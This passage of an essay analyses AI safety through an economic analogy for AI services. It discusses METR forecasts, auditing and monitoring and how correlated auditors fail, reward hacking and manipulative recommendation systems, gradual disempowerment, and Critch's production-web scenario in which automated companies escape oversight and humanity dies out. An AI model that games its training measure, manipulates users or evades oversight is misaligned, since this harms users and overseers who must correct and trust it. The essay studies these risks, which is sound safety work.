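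In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) turned METR's estimate into a forecast for the AI Futures Project. They calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its former rate. A forecasting model by Kokotajlo, one of the authors, gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and most of these do not allow for further acceleration from automation.

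Progress is uneven across the tasks that make up research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Building benchmarks is one of the research tasks that Drexler expected AI to take over bit by bit, so people may still be needed for some parts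 of the process after others are automated. That fits reinvestment well, but a single general agent could have the same uneven abilities.

These measurements cannot show which picture is right, because both predict faster progress. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher doesn't help either, since a company could replace its staff with one agent or with thousands of narrow services. When Anthropic's models help train their successors, Drexler can call this a service building new services and Kokotajlo a system improving itself. To choose between these descriptions, researchers would need to know whether the models pursue aims that last beyond their assignments, and whether people still decide what the next model will be like.

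The evidence also doesn't establish whether improvement is spreading across an industry. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the calculation includes other laboratories' models. This could be because progress is slower at those laboratories, or because the estimate is very sensitive to the choice of models.

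## What the analogy says about risk and safety

If AI develops like an economy, people who want to make it safe can learn from how societies deal with firms. Hadshar and TJ suggest several lessons, most of them in a few sentences. Each relies on a feature of the human economy that AI services might lack.

### Customers, regulators and readable connections

If people are customers rather than principals, they need to ask more than whether an AI system is loyal. They can also ask whether a service works as advertised, whether they could switch to a rival, and who pays if it harms somebody else. These questions suit the problems Hadshar and TJ had in mind, which involve many people and many AI systems, because loyalty isn't enough there. Two companies could each have a perfectly loyal AI negotiator and still agree on a deal that poisons a river. Economists have long experience with such harms.

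Hadshar and TJ had good reason to doubt that the change matters in theory. A patient is a surgeon's customer but can't judge the surgery and has to trust the surgeon, so the principal-agent problem remains. Customers are better off when they can tell good work from bad and switch providers. But in CAIS, people would see only the end of a long chain of services and would depend on the intermediate services to choose their suppliers well.

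Suppliers can also influence what customers choose. Drexler's report warns of "unconstrained seductive and addictive services", which Hadshar and TJ compare to firms that manipulate consumers. They say this corresponds roughly to reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well on the measure its developers trained it on without doing what they wanted. For example, a developer that wants people to enjoy its videos might train a recommendation system to maximise viewing time, and the system may learn to encourage compulsive viewing. Developers can spot many kinds of reward hacking by looking at the result, but manipulation is harder to detect because it changes the judgment of the people who would otherwise complain. Competition may make manipulation worse, since a more addictive service can win customers from its rivals.

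Governments restrain firms where customers can't or won't, especially when a product harms people who neither buy nor sell it. In CAIS, security services do this by validating, monitoring and auditing other systems. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly describes overseeing current AI by auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents.

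An auditing service can't replace a government regulator unless someone gives it similar powers, such as the power to fine a firm or close it. Without them, it can only report faults. Customers also have little reason to pay for audits that protect strangers, so a market may supply too few unless the law requires them.

Auditors also need oversight. Courts, journalists and voters oversee human regulators. If AI systems do the auditing, either people or other AI systems must check their work, and those other systems need checking in turn. Using several auditors helps if they make different mistakes. If two auditors each miss one fault in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If both run on the same foundation model, they may miss the same faults, in which case the second adds little. Only a few companies make frontier models, so independent auditors could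 be scarce.

Dividing AI into services might make auditing easier. Researchers often call a large neural network a black box because they struggle to work out why it produces a given output. Hadshar and TJ point out that an economy of services would contain many black boxes with connections between them. If a research service sends a chemistry service a request for a compound and passes the reply to a purchasing service, an auditor could follow the requests without understanding how any of the three works internally.

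This helps only if people can read the connections. Developers might design them to be readable, or the connections might turn out that way if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true (roughly, that different minds tend to divide the world into the same concepts). Otherwise, as Hadshar and TJ acknowledge, a collection of services may be little easier to interpret than a single agent. Today's agents mostly exchange ordinary text, but the communication overheads that Kim and colleagues measured give developers a reason to switch to something more compact.

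Also, even if people can read the connections between the boxes, they can't see inside each one. The AI Security Institute's report examines how well today's oversight would work as AI becomes more capable, and what could weaken it.

### Why economies serve people

All these measures assume an economy that works broadly in people's favour, with rules to correct the exceptions. Hadshar and TJ say only that the economy serves human needs to some extent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why it does in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Hadshar and TJ had thanked Kulveit and his co-author Nora Ammann for conversations and comments on the post.

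Their explanation is that the economy depends on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes on paying for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. These figures overlap because workers spend much of what they earn. People sometimes steer firms deliberately, through boycotts, strikes and choices about where to work, but most of their influence is a by-product of earning and spending. For example, a shopper can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages and the shopper earns wages too.

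If AI does the work, workers lose their wages and spend less unless governments or owners share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change, because firms that insist on close human oversight will lose to firms that don't. Employers of humans also pay payroll contributions and follow safety rules that have few equivalents for AI, and people have less reason to train for a job they expect AI to take.

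Hadshar and TJ describe two forms of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich, for example through shares or a basic income, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. Eventually almost all economic activity serves AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure for purposes that mean nothing to people. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks wealthy.

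This also affects the comparison between security services and governments. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits rather than from its citizens' work has little incentive to represent them, and AI-driven companies can use their growing wealth to influence it. Regulators could therefore become less dependable as the need for them grows. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop this process, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A political backlash might interrupt that progress, particularly if many people lost their jobs early on.

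The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had imagined an extreme version in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with machines, each time for good commercial reasons. The company, now owned by an automated investment fund, sells batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone.

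Alexander saw a problem with his own scenario, which was that every chain of companies should end with a human customer. The first companies have to sell to people, the next can sell to those companies, and so on. The exception would be a closed loop, such as a steelmaker and a maker of mining robots that could keep trading with each other whether or not anybody else wanted steel or robots. But nobody would have a reason to finance such a loop, so it would have to form by accident. He was more worried about long chains. If each of a hundred layers between a mining company and a person is slightly out of line with what the next one wants, the mining company could end up far out of line with what the person wants. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on loops or long chains, because people can remain customers and still matter less as their share of spending falls.

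### The production web

Andrew Critch, a researcher who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, described in March 2021 how an economy might leave people behind. His "production web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), develops as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and technology companies use it to build software that advises managers. Managers find that the software can do almost their whole job.
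2. Companies that don't adopt the software fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.
3. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other and with new robotic manufacturers. Eventually they can operate without any outside suppliers.
4. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers retire on generous terms.
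5. People can buy plentiful goods at very low prices. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a useful record of their transactions. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
6. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they rely on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies out.

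Critch then varies the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. In these stories, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going.

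Hadshar and TJ suggest that Critch and Drexler may have similar futures in mind but different purposes, with Critch exploring threats and Drexler exploring possible designs. That is fair, but it leaves a gap in the safety case. Critch's story also has specialised producers, trade and continuous reinvestment, so an economy of AI services would need something more to avoid the same ending. Thinking of people as customers would give little warning, since customers do very well until late in the story. Critch notes that antitrust law, which judges companies by consumer welfare, would provide few grounds for objection.

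### Would competition push people out?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the main reply in the comments on Critch's post. He asked why a company whose AI systems served its shareholders' interests would end up maximising production. Such a company would automate, trade and invest as efficiently as its rivals, and he couldn't see at what point it would start using its resources against those interests. Competition might force everyone to invest heavily, but that doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. He thought preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time. A group that cared about people could secure a rapidly rising quality of life for everyone with a small fraction of its initial wealth.

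This cost matters more if it is paid continually than if it is paid once. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year, and one of them reinvests everything. If the other sets aside 1% of its wealth for people at the start and reinvests the rest, it will always have 99% as much invested as its rival. If it spends 1% of its returns on people every year, it grows at 9.9%, so it has about 91% as much as its rival after a century and 40% after a thousand years. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest when a single endowment is enough to provide for people.

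Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on. He imagined a company board that regularly meets its automated chief executive to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to carry on without meetings, even though it warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch also warned against treating nearly aligned systems as perfectly aligned, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

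Critch also drew on Dai's argument that groups with unified values coordinate better. The parts of each organisation that work on production might cooperate so well with each other that they overwhelm the people they work for. Christiano replied that the companies in the production web are competitors, so they wouldn't have the advantage Dai described. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose ground, while one that sold them at a profit would benefit America. Critch answered that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies that served their shareholders could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why companies that ignored people would win.

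Another commenter questioned Christiano's starting point, since companies try to raise the value of their shares, which isn't the same as benefiting shareholders. A shareholder may live in a society that the company poisons, or own shares in a rival that it destroys. An AI system could therefore serve a company's official purpose faithfully and still harm the company's owners. Christiano's reply is also less reassuring for people who own no shares, who would depend on the generosity of owners or the state if they lost their wages.

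Shah thought that Critch's story was plausible because companies fail to coordinate and AI systems fail to do what people intend, and that greatly reducing either failure would make it implausible. Critch agreed, though they differed on which problem needed more research. If they are right, better rules between companies and more reliable AI systems can partly substitute for each other.

### TJ's four classes of criticism

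In 2023, TJ sorted criticisms of CAIS into four classes: services will turn into agents, security will require aligned agents anyway, agents can do what services can't, and integrated agents are more efficient once they have enough data and computing power. TJ relates these to three qualities that engineers want in a design. The first is that it keeps working as conditions change. If services turn into agents, a theory of services no longer describes the system it was used to build. The second is that people can control the design, and a theory of services can't explain how to do that if security requires aligned agents. The last two criticisms concern the third quality, which is that the design is useful enough to justify its cost.

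The claims about emergent agents and about security are logically independent, because all four combinations of answers are possible:

| Do the services turn into an agent? | Does security require aligned agents? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | CAIS avoids both problems |
| Yes | No | Developers can make the services safe by easier means, and the agent that emerges may be aligned as a result |
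| No | Yes | Developers must align the agents that guard the system, although the system as a whole never acts as one agent |
| Yes | Yes | CAIS doesn't avoid the problem of aligning agents |

Building bounded services could be an easier route to aligned agents than building agents from the start, but only if the agent that emerges from the services is also safe. Services that behave well separately might not do so in combination. In Critch's story, for example, each company satisfies the people it deals with well enough to stay in business.

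The combination that avoids both problems isn't necessarily safe either. The companies in the production web never merge into one agent, and Critch thinks an agreement to limit competition is missing, rather than a better-aligned guard. None of TJ's four classes quite covers a market that harms people while remaining a market.

Alexander raised a version of the problem with security in 2016. He feared that automating companies would turn the political problem of regulating them into the scientific problem of giving AI the right goals. If a government banned Uber, for example, a programmer could write a ride-sharing app that took payment in Bitcoin and paid anyone who supplied its computing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running.

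The claims about cost also matter for safety. A single sufficiently valuable task that only agents can do would give companies a reason to build them, even if services were cheaper for everything else. Agents could then outcompete services even if services were easier to control, unless customers or governments were willing to pay for that control.

### Rules for markets of AI agents

More recent proposals treat an economy of AI agents as something to design. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", which says that general ability might first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not AGIs individually. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do. They propose placing such agents in "sandbox economies", where market rules govern transactions and agents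 have reputations that others can check. Auditing and oversight would help limit the risks that agents create together.

This proposal resembles Drexler's idea that generality can belong to a collection, and Hadshar and TJ's suggestion that economics can help explain how the collection behaves. But the resemblance doesn't show that the 2022 post influenced the proposal. Tomašev and colleagues give a more immediate reason for the proposal, which is the rapid deployment of agents that can use tools, communicate and coordinate.

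*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper Tomašev also worked on, classifies economies of AI agents by whether people create them deliberately and by how easily effects pass between them and the human economy. By default, AI agents will take part in the existing economy. A deliberately sealed sandbox would stop an agent market's instability from spreading to people before anyone could respond. But a completely isolated market couldn't supply people with anything.

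This proposal uses separation from the human economy as a safeguard, whereas in Critch's story that separation is a danger. In the proposal, people control the boundary and can shut down the sandbox, which contains only software and play money. They have much less power over the companies in Critch's story, which own mines, factories and power stations and no longer need human suppliers.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) builds on the patchwork hypothesis and proposes institutions to govern agent economies. It leaves for later work how to detect AGI-level ability, whether in one system or across many, and how to certify agents as safe without penalising those who comply. If certification is expensive and customers can't see its benefits, uncertified agents will be cheaper and may take over the market. Countries could face the same problem, as in Critch's version with automated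 banks, where the companies go wherever the rules are loosest.
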